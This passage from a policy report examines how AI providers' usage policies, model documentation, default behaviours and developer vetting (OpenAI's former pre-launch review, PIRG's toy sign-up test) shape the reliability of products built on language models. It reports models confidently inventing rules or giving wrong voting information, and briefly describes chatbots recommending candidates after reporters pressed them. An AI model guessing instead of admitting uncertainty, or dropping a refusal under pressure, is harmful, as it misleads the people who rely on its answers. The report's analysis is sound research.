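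Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk domains without human supervision. Supervision could mean watching a dashboard of a thousand decisions rather than reviewing each one. In medicine, however, Google has been the strictest of the three. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) prohibited developers from using its models in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, with no exception for products that have a doctor check the answers. According to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, the version dated March 2026 still bars clinical use.

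| Provider | What the rule covers | Human role | Must the affected person learn that AI was used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Advice and decisions in eleven defined areas | A qualified person reviews the recommendation before use | Yes |
| OpenAI | Tools giving licensed advice; automated high-stakes actions | "Appropriate involvement" of a professional; human review | Its usage policies contain no general duty |
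| Google | Automated decisions that harm people's rights; medical use of the Gemini API | Supervision of decisions; no permitted route for medical advice in the 2024 terms | Its prohibited-use policy contains no general duty |

A developer who switches providers may therefore have to add or remove safeguards even though the product and its risks have stayed the same.

### Whether documents reach developers

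A provider can send a document to an account holder, but the person who writes the system prompt may never see it. Anthropic emails its customers when it updates the usage policy, while OpenAI offers a form for people who want to hear about changes. If a contractor holds the account, as might be the case with Alilo's toy bunny, the email may never reach the company that sells the product.

The documents can also conflict with each other. In 2025, Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, a help page for developers, listed professional review and disclosure among its "additional safety recommendations", although the usage policy already required both for high-risk uses. A developer of a medical product who read only the help page could easily have mistaken these requirements for advice.

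Model cards often omit the information developers most need. A 2024 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Card writers filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little documentation, weekly downloads rose moderately. This suggests that documentation influences some developers' choices, though downloads don't show whether anyone read about the limitations. Large providers also publish much fuller cards than the typical uploader.

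*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of the large providers. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group averaging 36. Part of the drop since 2024 may come from changes to the indicators, and this time the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

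Thirty-six of the indicators concern what happens after release, such as whether a provider documents responsible use, describes the protections it offers outside developers, and explains how and how often it enforces its usage policy. Companies were especially secretive about how people use their models and with what effects, so a furniture shop's developer usually can't look up how similar products have failed.

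Providers that mainly sell to businesses were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers or to both, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation before they buy. But the index measures how much providers disclose, not how useful it is to developers. Since 2025 it has also merged its category for limitations into a broader one for risks, so a provider could score well by covering biological threats thoroughly while saying little about models inventing policies.

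Documentation might work better if developers saw it while building. Farsight (2024), a tool from Google researchers, responds to the prompt a developer is writing by showing news stories about related AI failures and a list of possible harms. In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants became better at identifying a prompt's harms on their own after using Farsight. The study did not measure whether their finished products had better safeguards. A provider's interface could warn about reliability in the same way. If a prompt asks for court citations and no documents are attached, the interface could show how often the model invents cases in that setup.

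### Turning a general warning into a usable one

Suppose the model in the furniture shop's assistant comes with the warning "Use with caution in high-risk domains." The shop's developer may not consider sofa returns a high-risk domain. Even if the developer does, the warning doesn't help it decide whether to pay for checks. Checks are worthwhile only above an error rate of 1 percent, and the warning is equally true at 0.5 percent and at 6 percent. If every model carries the same warning, it can't help a developer choose between models either.

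A measured error rate on a named task can change the developer's estimate. Koenecke and colleagues' results for Whisper would have supported a warning like this:

> We tested this model on 13,140 clips of recorded speech, averaging ten seconds each. In 1.4 percent of the clips, it added words that nobody had said. About 4 in 10 of these additions were potentially harmful, such as an invented health condition. Additions were more common for speakers who paused often. We have not tested the model on medical appointments. Keep the audio, and have somebody check the transcript against it before adding the transcript to a patient's record.

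Like error rates for medical notes, this rate needs a stated unit. A 15-minute recording contains 90 ten-second clips. If 1.4 percent of clips contained an addition and errors were independent, the chance of at least one addition in the recording would be 1 − 0.986^90, or about 72 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, but a hospital could see at once that it needed a check. The warning also lists what nobody has tested, so the hospital knows it must run its own trial.

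A provider can't measure every task, and its error rate may not hold for a developer's prompt, documents and users. It would therefore have to publish both the test and the result, so that developers could rerun the test on their own setup. Wan and colleagues found that providers often give too little detail about their evaluations for outsiders to reproduce them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that may have seen the answers in training can look more reliable than it is, so an error rate published without that information could itself mislead developers.

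### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that plan to build on it the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
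- its acceptable use policy
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- instructions for integrating it
- information about its training data

The required documentation includes a usage policy but not an error rate on any task. A provider could argue that a general description of the model's weaknesses meets the duty. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so a developer who downloads a smaller open model may have no right to this information.

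These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply. The 2026 changes to the Act's timetable postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, they now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

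The postponed rules come closest to requiring a usable warning. A high-risk system's instructions must state its accuracy, how its maker measured that accuracy, and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Deployers must assign human oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene. For most products built on a language model, the application developer will have to state the accuracy, and will need to measure the finished product rather than quote the model's benchmark scores. Until the rules apply, an employer that screens applicants with Claude has a contractual duty to provide human review, but the Act doesn't yet require human oversight.

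A support chatbot like Aesthetify's usually falls outside the high-risk category. Since August 2026, its provider has had to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious.

### Whether documents only shift the blame

Providers have an incentive to write warnings and rules that make the customer responsible. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's alert, describes OpenAI's October 2025 changes as essentially an attempt to limit liability. The model kept answering legal and medical questions as before. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), the lawyer Brenda Leong agrees that OpenAI meant to shift as much responsibility as possible to users. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, suggests that OpenAI could countersue a user who accused it of malpractice, because the user would have broken its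 terms. He expects the policy to mainly hurt people without lawyers, who will keep asking ChatGPT for legal advice.

This criticism is strongest when a provider forbids something that its own product readily does for the public, because end users can't easily add safeguards. An application developer can hire a reviewer or limit what its product does, so a rule that makes the developer responsible for errors applies to someone who can reduce them. The rule still has to be specific enough to act on.

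Other people can also enforce explicit rules. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) advises product teams that a customer or their own legal department can now hold them to the duties the policy spells out. For example, a hospital buying a triage assistant built on Claude can ask the seller who the qualified reviewer is and how long they spend on each answer. Courts could use the rules too. The judges in Hamm asked whether a careful company would have foreseen its chatbot's false answer. A developer would struggle to argue that it could not have known if its contract had named the risk and required a review.

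Roberts doubts that terms like OpenAI's will be enough to protect the provider, and a provider's own documents can be used against it. If a provider publishes a 3 percent error rate for a task and keeps selling the model for that task, an injured person can use the figure to show that the provider knew about the errors. A warning such as "use with caution" carries much less of that risk, so a provider's lawyers may prefer it unless customers or the law require a number.

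## Default settings and default behaviour

A default is what a model or its developer interface does unless the developer changes it. A developer who has never opened the provider's usage policy still gets the behaviour the provider trained into the model and the settings it chose for the interface. The trained behaviour also applies wherever the model is used, including through Amazon Bedrock and from downloaded weights, where the provider sees no requests.

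A model's default behaviours include answering "I don't know", declining to make up a returns policy, and suggesting that someone see a doctor. Training makes these behaviours likely but can't guarantee them. Default settings are part of the interface and control things such as whether the model can search the web, whether answers include citations, which filters run, and which version of the model replies. Software applies these settings to every request, so a developer can be sure that search is on, but not that it will find the right page.

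### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess partly because of how tests are scored. They checked ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower under the rubric than a fair answer that contains a false statement.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. But a test that only marks answers right or wrong gives the last three all zero. Human raters add to the problem because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models trained on those ratings pick up the same preference.

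Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each test question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. The furniture shop's threshold of 99 percent would mean a penalty of 99 points.

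Ideally, the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. Providers have the same problem when they choose one default for every product. A developer could write its own confidence threshold, t, into the system prompt, but would have to test whether the model's answers changed with the threshold.

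### Abstention and disclaimers

The newest models are much better at declining questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark of hard factual questions (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Right answers raise a model's score, wrong ones lower it, and declining leaves it unchanged. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than they were wrong. By the following autumn, the best score on a harder version of the test was 54 out of 100, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

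The table shows estimates of how two leading models got their scores. Only the net scores and the 68 percent are published figures. The others follow from how the test is scored.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | About 22% | About 10% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model tested, but it gave nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. A developer who picked a model by accuracy alone would choose the one that guesses more. It can also mislead to look only at the questions a model didn't get right and compare how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent, but its net score implies that it answered fewer than half of all the questions correctly.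 The benchmark tests what models remember, so it doesn't measure how often a support bot will say things that aren't in the documents it has.

Medical disclaimers have become much rarer in AI models' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from five companies on 500 medical questions from real internet searches, asking each question three times. The average share of answers in which the model stated that it was not a medical professional fell from 26.3 percent for models released in 2022 to 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

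Those averages make the trend look smoother than it is. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added disclaimers to 57.2 percent of its answers. The study also reports that disclaimers on medical images fell to 1.05 percent in 2025, but this doesn't match its own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash added one to 68.8 percent of its answers about chest X-rays, and averaging the four 2025 models gives roughly 10 percent.

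A developer who relied on the model to add medical disclaimers would have lost them by upgrading, even if the developer's own code stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health, GPT-4 in 43.7 percent and GPT-4.5 in none. Fewer disclaimers don't necessarily make answers less safe. The study did not count advice to see a doctor, which is probably more useful to a patient than a reminder that the model isn't one.

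### The app and the developer interface

A developer who tries a question in the ChatGPT or Claude app is using a finished product, and the same model may behave differently through the API.

| Default | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider writes it | The developer writes it, or there is none |
| Web search | Usually available | Usually off until the developer adds it |
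| Citations | Usually appear with search results | The developer often has to request or display them |
| Filters | The provider chooses them for the public | Some always run, while others are optional or adjustable |
| Model version | Changes when the provider updates the app | The developer chooses a fixed version or a name that moves to the newest one |

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps and notes that they don't apply to the API. The caution that impressed a developer in the app may therefore come from instructions that their own product lacks.

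Whether this matters was disputed before the American midterm elections of November 2026. A nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI services, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated.

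Anthropic responded that the testers had done part of the work through its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers said they had compared Claude's answers there with those on the web and found them similar. Both statements come from NPR's reporting, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The comparison was internal, so outsiders can't tell how many answers it covered or how close the two sets were.

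Neither account should reassure a company that wants to build a voter-information bot on Claude. If Anthropic is right, the bot will lack safeguards the company saw in the app. If the testers are right, those safeguards do little to stop Claude from giving a wrong registration deadline, and the bot will probably make the same mistakes. Anthropic has since updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve Claude's answers to requests for voting advice, but the bot's developer would have to write similar instructions itself. Anthropic's published figures on election use don't cover such bots either. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and gives its results for the consumer app.

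Even with search turned on, the seven services got many voting rules wrong, though they gave about ten citations per answer (1,571,181 citations across 151,872 answers). Default behaviour can also vary with the language. In Spanish, 32 percent of the voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English, so a developer who tests only in English could underestimate how often a bilingual bot will fail to answer.

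Researchers have run into the same difference between apps and developer interfaces. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), people who had tested models on election questions through developer interfaces warned that the answers don't always match those from the web versions. Sharma and colleagues also used developer interfaces, with default settings meant to imitate how patients use the models, and they recommend that future studies compare these interfaces with the apps. A patient using an app in 2025 may have seen more or fewer disclaimers than the study found.

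### What developers may change

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both contain rules that nobody can override and defaults that a developer can change. A developer working for a furniture shop, for example, can give the model a new name, limit it to questions about sofas, or tell it to answer only from the shop's documents. Under Anthropic's constitution, developers can't turn Claude against the people who use their product. Whatever the developer writes, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

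These limits protect users from a hostile developer better than from a mistaken one. Both companies forbid their models to deceive users in ways that harm them, but giving a typical returns rule when the shop's own is missing isn't an attempt to deceive anyone. A shop's developer who writes "always give the customer a definite answer" probably wants to sound helpful. The instruction breaks no obvious rule, but it discourages the model from saying "I don't know".

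### A refund rule that nobody wrote down

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant for a refund on a sofa whose leg broke during assembly. The shop's documents cover unopened goods and delivery damage, but not damage during assembly. If the default permits guessing, the assistant may reply that the customer can have a refund within 30 days. If the default requires a supporting passage, the assistant finds none, tells the customer that the documents don't cover this case, and passes the question to an employee.

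Requiring a source has costs. Suppose the assistant gets 10,000 questions a month, of which 400 concern rules that are missing from the documents. When it may guess, it gets 200 of those and 100 of the other 9,600 wrong. That makes 300 errors, the 3 percent error rate from the earlier example. When it needs a source, it declines 95 percent of the 400, but also 5 percent of the 9,600, because search sometimes misses the right passage. It passes these 860 questions to staff. Suppose that an employee's reply costs $5, and that one in ten of these customers gives up waiting, which costs the shop $20 in lost business. Suppose also that checking each answer for a source adds a second or two and costs one cent.

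| Monthly result | Guessing allowed | Source required |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 105 |
| Cost of wrong answers, at $200 each | $60,000 | $21,000 |
| Staff replies | $0 | $4,300 |
| Customers who give up | $0 | $1,720 |
| Source checks | $0 | $100 |
| Total | $60,000 | $27,120 |

In this invented example, requiring a source prevents 195 wrong answers and costs an extra $6,120, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than about $31. A film recommender's mistakes cost less than that, so it would be better off guessing. If the shop bears only $40 of each $200 loss, it still gains $1,680 a month, but a few more impatient customers could lead it to switch the requirement off.

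Of the 860 declined questions, 480 had an answer in the documents. Declining these is most likely to annoy customers, and better search would make it happen less often. From the other 380, the shop can learn which rules it needs to write. If the model guessed instead, those gaps would stay hidden until a customer complained.

### Objections to strong defaults

Strong defaults can frustrate competent developers. A company whose software already checks every citation doesn't need the model to decline to provide them, and a novelist's assistant is supposed to make things up. The best solution is to make defaults quick to change. This works better for interface settings than for trained habits, because a developer's instructions may not overcome a model's excessive caution. Kalai and colleagues' proposal would help here, since a model trained to follow a stated threshold could answer more or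 less cautiously on request.

If a default is easy to change, some developers will switch it off for bad reasons, such as a manager disliking "I don't know" in a demonstration. Others may unknowingly copy a template that switches it off. But a provider can see a changed setting in requests made directly to its interface, and a medical product with the source requirement turned off would be a good candidate for usage review. If the off switch mentioned invented policies, developers would also learn about the risk when deciding whether to use it.

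End users can also undo a default that depends only on training or instructions. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all declined at first. After two or three prompts, in which the reporters often mentioned being "in a hurry", all but Gemini suggested candidates.

The hardest objection to answer is that defaults create a false sense of security. Suppose the furniture shop paid an employee $2 to check each answer, and the employee caught every error. Once the default requires sources, the shop decides to stop checking. About 1.15 percent of the answers that the assistant still gives are wrong, and these errors cost an average of $2.30 per answer. The shop saves $2 on the check, so it loses 30 cents per answer. With guessing allowed, it would have lost $4 per answer. The default therefore makes dropping the check a much cheaper mistake, but may also make that mistake more common.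 At the same error rate, a pharmacy whose wrong answers cost $20,000 each would lose about $230 per unchecked answer, so it should keep human review whatever the default is.

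## Vetting developers before they get access or launch

Vetting requires a provider to find out what each developer is building, such as a pharmacy assistant or a film recommender, which it doesn't need to know if it sets one default for every product. It can do this before it grants access or before the product goes live. OpenAI ran the largest trial of vetting from 2020 to early 2023.

### OpenAI's pre-launch review

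OpenAI opened its API in 2020 to sell access to its language model GPT-3. Developers joined a waiting list, and once admitted, they needed a second approval before launching a product. In its post announcing the API, OpenAI said its reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. OpenAI worried most about products that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It considered a product safer if a person checked the output, software filtered it, or the developer limited the topics and length of the text.

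Almost every product built on GPT-3 needed OpenAI's approval before launch. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a guide for developers, OpenAI counted an application as live once it served more than five people, including colleagues. A developer who launched without approval could lose access immediately.

OpenAI later collected the answers through a Pre-Launch Review Request form. Developers described the product in at most five lines, gave the limits on input and output length, and listed their customers and safeguards. They also sent a video of the running product, at most two minutes per feature, that included at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a question or a refusal.

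This vetting would have caught some of the failures in the earlier sections. OpenAI would have learned from a truthful answer about end users that the Kumma bear was a toy, although a two-minute video would not have shown conversations that became explicit only after ten minutes. The video would also have been a poor test of a support bot. An irrelevant input, such as a request for a poem, shows whether the bot stays on topic, but Aesthetify's bot failed on a relevant question that its documents didn't answer.

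The form's guidance never mentioned an error rate, but it suggested that developers describe any data they had collected on output quality, so a careful developer could have reported one. A developer who sincerely believed that errors were too rare to check for could have answered every question truthfully and passed. The approval process targeted misuse, though Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* describes it as a way to prevent accidental as well as intentional misuse.

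At first the reviewers had few apps to review. Nine months after launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* reported just over 300 live apps, an average of about one new app a day, while tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform. OpenAI then relaxed the review process in three steps.

| From | To start building | To launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Join a waiting list | Wait for approval |
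| 18 November 2021 | Sign up, in supported countries | Wait for approval |
| 25 October 2022 | Sign up | Submit a form, then launch at once |
| 1 March 2023 | Sign up | Nothing |

When OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list, it credited better safeguards, including its ability to review applications before they went live. In October 2022, it switched to a shorter review form, according to an update quoted in *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The form still asked for a description and a screen recording, but developers could launch as soon as they had sent it, provided they followed OpenAI's policies.

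### Why OpenAI stopped

According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models*, a spokesperson said OpenAI ended the review because it had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" and its monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year. OpenAI would now look for problems in developers' traffic and investigate where necessary. TechCrunch added that OpenAI was under growing pressure to make a profit and that an automated system would let it approve more developers.

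Monitoring has an advantage over a form, because whoever writes the form has to guess what will go wrong. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), Peter Welinder, then an OpenAI vice president, called the rate of misuse found so far "really, really low".

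But both arguments are about misuse, not honest mistakes about the model's reliability. In the announcement that ended the review, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI also limited the default storage of customers' data to 30 days and offered stricter options, which left less text to monitor. The same announcement opened the Whisper API, so a company that wanted to use it to transcribe doctors' appointments, as Hint Health later did, never had to tell OpenAI in a pre-launch form. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI now asks developers to consider for themselves whether the model fits their purpose and to test it on a wide range of inputs, but a developer who misjudges the model will usually decide that it fits.

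The high approval rate has at least three possible explanations. Most applications may have carried little risk. The questions may have been too weak to reveal the risky applications. Or the form may have led developers to add safeguards, so that products deserved approval by the time OpenAI decided.

Some evidence supports the last explanation. In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, started by jkane, an OpenAI employee said that staff tried to give refused applicants feedback so they could change the product to meet the safety policies. Another developer in the thread wanted approval first and time to improve some aspects later, because dealing with every concern might take too long. At least some developers therefore felt pressure to change their products, but OpenAI has not said how many did.

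| Explanation | Changes while preparing for or going through review | Serious faults in reviewed products | Serious faults in similar products that nobody reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little risk | Few | Rare | Rare |
| Weak questions | Few | Common | Common |
| The form improved products | Many | Rare | Common |

The share of applications approved at the first attempt can't separate the explanations, because a developer may add a safeguard while filling in the form. Separating them requires comparing reviewed products with unreviewed ones. But comparing products from before and after the review ended in March 2023 would be misleading. On the day it ended, OpenAI also began selling a model at a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models, which probably attracted different developers.

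A provider could run a better test now by picking 1,000 new high-risk products, reviewing a random half before launch, and putting the same test questions to all of them three months later. If 20 percent of the unreviewed products and 12 percent of the reviewed ones had a serious fault, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The provider could also add invented applications with known faults to the reviewers' queue, without telling them, and count how many they approved to measure how weak the review questions were.

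### PIRG's sign-up test

In March 2026 PIRG, the group that had tested Kumma, published *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, a report on how easily a toymaker can get access to a model. Its testers signed up as developers under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required little more than an email address and a credit card and asked "no substantive vetting questions", Landymore reported in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether the product was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes on each.

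The 15 minutes are less worrying than the fact that a developer can take a prototype to market without further review. The bears were simulations that no child used, and a provider has little reason to stop anyone from building a prototype. The test also could not show how the companies would have reacted to a real toy's traffic. However, OpenAI has had no later check for products built on its API since 2023.

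In reply, OpenAI told PIRG that it has strict policies on minors, acts against developers who break them, and runs classifiers on its services. It had previously said that toymakers were responsible for keeping children safe. Neither statement explains why OpenAI doesn't ask developers whether they are making a toy. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone planning a product for children. With such a list, a provider would not have to guess from system prompts which customers make toys.

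Setting rules without asking developers questions doesn't seem to work well either. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys described as running on Google's Gemini models.

The sign-up process also affects whether a ban lasts, because a banned company can easily come back if an email address and a payment card are enough to open an account. FoloToy still advertised OpenAI's GPT-5.1 after OpenAI suspended it, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's downloadable models.

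### Vetting for other purposes

Providers already vet some customers, mostly to keep out people with bad intentions. Anthropic has verification programmes for customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences, where a defender and an attacker may send the same request. Microsoft limits some services, such as facial recognition, to customers who apply and describe their use. These checks establish who the customer is and what they intend to do. A legitimate hospital would pass even if it had badly misjudged how often its AI scribe gets notes wrong. To find such misjudgments, a provider could reuse the verified identity and recorded purpose, but it would need to ask different questions.

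App platforms have more experience with reviewing products. In 2018, Facebook extended its review to every app that used its platform's APIs, and planned to enrol existing apps whose developers hadn't applied (Awasthy, 2018, *Improved Facebook App Review Process*). So a platform can introduce vetting after thousands of products are live. Facebook also tells refused developers why, and it blocks an app's permissions if the app moves to an unverified business. A similar rule for language models might have helped with Tessa, whose supplier changed the product after launch.

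OpenAI now reviews apps for the directory inside ChatGPT. Developers submit testing scenarios and release notes, according to TestingCatalog's *Early look at new app submission flow for ChatGPT apps*. This comes closer to what a reliability check would need than the GPT-3 form did, but the review can be slow. In the forum thread *I submitted an app, how long should the review process take?*, one developer reported submitting an app in December 2025 and receiving a rejection on 2 March 2026. In *Faster Apps review for already approved Apps*, a developer who found a bug after approval expected to wait another three months for the corrected version. Another, in *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, was reluctant to make small improvements if each approval took 90 days.

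People who are approved quickly have less reason to post, so these complaints don't show how long a typical wait is. They do show how a review can make products worse. A developer who learns that its assistant invents a refund rule should correct it the same day, but if the corrected version has to wait three months for review, users will keep getting the invented rule until then.

Automation can remove some of the delay. Shopify, which hosts online shops, added an AI check that developers run before they submit an app, after a surge in submissions lengthened its queue. According to Shopify's *App Store review updates*, the check takes two minutes. OpenAI shows developers of ChatGPT plugins a list of automated findings to fix before they upload a new version.

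Amazon's shop shows how relying on labels can fail. Amazon says that brands need approval to sell AI toys. For *Amazon Requires Approval for AI Toys, but Kid-Labeled Ones Still Showed Up*, Hale (2026) searched its American site for eight toys named in news reports. Seven didn't appear, but similar toys labelled for children did. Daily Voice reports that many listings promoted toys for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. Comparing the two would have revealed the contradiction, so whoever vets a product has to check the developer's answers against the product itself.

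### A tiered design

A provider could ask most developers for very little and reserve its reviewers for products where errors would do the most harm. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Product | Before launch | When the developer must renew |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, with up to 25 people who know they are testing it | Nothing | When more people start to use it |
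| Ordinary product, such as the furniture shop's assistant | Four multiple-choice questions and an automatic test; the developer sees the result and may launch anyway | When it moves into a high-risk area or becomes available to children |
| Product in a high-risk area, or for children | A questionnaire, a test set and a decision within two weeks | When it gets a new audience, task or model, or less human review |

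The four multiple-choice questions would cover what the product does, who uses it, whether children might use it, and whether anyone checks its answers. The automatic test would ask about 20 things that the product's documents don't cover. It is the usage review test with made-up questions, except that the developer runs it on the finished product. If a developer saw three invented rules in 20 answers, it would have reason to doubt its own estimate before any customer saw an invented rule.

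The high-risk questionnaire should ask for facts that a mistaken developer is unlikely to have:

- How many answers did you test, who graded them, and how many were wrong?
- What does the product do when its documents don't contain the answer?
- Who checks the answers before anyone relies on them, and how long do they spend on each?
- How many errors did that person catch when you planted some on purpose?

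A developer who hasn't measured an error rate would have to do so to complete the form. Measuring it could correct the developer's misjudgment even if the provider's reviewer only skimmed the reply. OpenAI's old form may also have improved products this way.

The test set might contain 100 questions, 80 from real users and 20 with a false premise or no answer in the documents. An expert should grade the answers, and the provider should add some questions that the developer hasn't seen. A test of this size finds products that fail often, but it can miss rarer errors. A product with a true error rate of 3 percent has only a 5 percent chance of answering all 100 questions correctly, but at 1 percent the chance is 37 percent. A pharmacy would therefore need a larger test or permanent human review. The provider could also require a person to check every answer at first, and relax that requirement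 as results come in, as Utah does with Nolla.

Renewal should apply only to changes that add risk. Corrections should go live immediately, with a repeat of the test afterwards.

### A legal-aid start-up

Suppose two founders build an assistant that explains eviction law to tenants in one American state. It searches the state's housing statutes, and the founders believe this stops it from making things up. They test it with 20 tenants, which requires no approval. Before the public launch, they tick the box for legal information, and the provider sends them the high-risk questionnaire.

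The founders haven't measured an error rate, so they collect 100 questions from a tenants' group and pay a lawyer to grade the answers. At five minutes each and $200 an hour, this costs about $1,670. Nine answers are wrong, mostly because the questions depend on city rules that the documents don't include. The lawyer also notices that 60 of the tenants asked about their own eviction notices. The founders had described the product as general information, but it gives individual advice, which Anthropic's usage policy would require a qualified person to review.

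They add the city rules and send questions about individual cases to lawyers who charge a reduced rate of $20 per check. In a new test, the error rate is about 1 percent. Suppose tenants ask 500 questions a month, a right answer is worth $100 to a tenant, and a wrong one costs $2,000 because people miss deadlines.

| Monthly result | As first built | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 455, worth $45,500 | 495, worth $49,500 |
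| Wrong answers | 45, costing $90,000 | 5, costing $10,000 |
| Lawyers' checks | None | 300, costing $6,000 |
| Net benefit | −$44,500 | $33,500 |

Running the original version instead of the improved one costs $78,000 a month, and waiting for approval costs $33,500 a month in lost help. A two-week review is therefore worthwhile if the founders would otherwise have taken more than about a week to discover the problem, and a three-month review is worthwhile only if they would have taken more than 39 days.

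Review also delays start-ups with sound products. Suppose one start-up in five has a fault like this, would take six months to notice it, and always fixes it during review. Reviewing a start-up then saves an average of 0.2 × 6 months × $78,000 a month, or $93,600. A delay of 2.8 months cancels that saving, so a two-week review is clearly worthwhile, but a three-month queue like the one app developers complain about does slightly more harm than good.

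### A firm that gives false answers

Suppose a competitor sells the same service but lies on the form. It claims that its two lawyers read every answer before the tenant sees it, and it submits 100 easy questions that it knows its product gets right. A reviewer who only reads the form will approve the competitor.

The provider could estimate the error rate by testing the product with its own questions, unless the firm has a person answer them during the test. After launch, the provider can compare the form with the traffic. If the product gives 600 answers a day and each takes five minutes to review, the two lawyers would have to work 50 hours a day between them. A provider that keeps the text can also often match a tenant's reply to the answer before it. If tenants regularly reply within 20 seconds of the model's answer, no lawyer can have read it first. Without the form, this check would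 have been much harder, because the provider would have had no stated review to compare with the traffic. The check doesn't work under zero data retention unless software makes the comparison in storage that the customer controls.

The form helps even when a firm is lying, not misjudging the model. The firm can no longer plead ignorance, and the provider can end its access for the false statement without having to prove that any particular answer from the model caused harm. A firm that sincerely writes "our product never invents anything" needs different treatment, because the test results may be enough to persuade it that it is wrong.

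### Cost, small developers and switching

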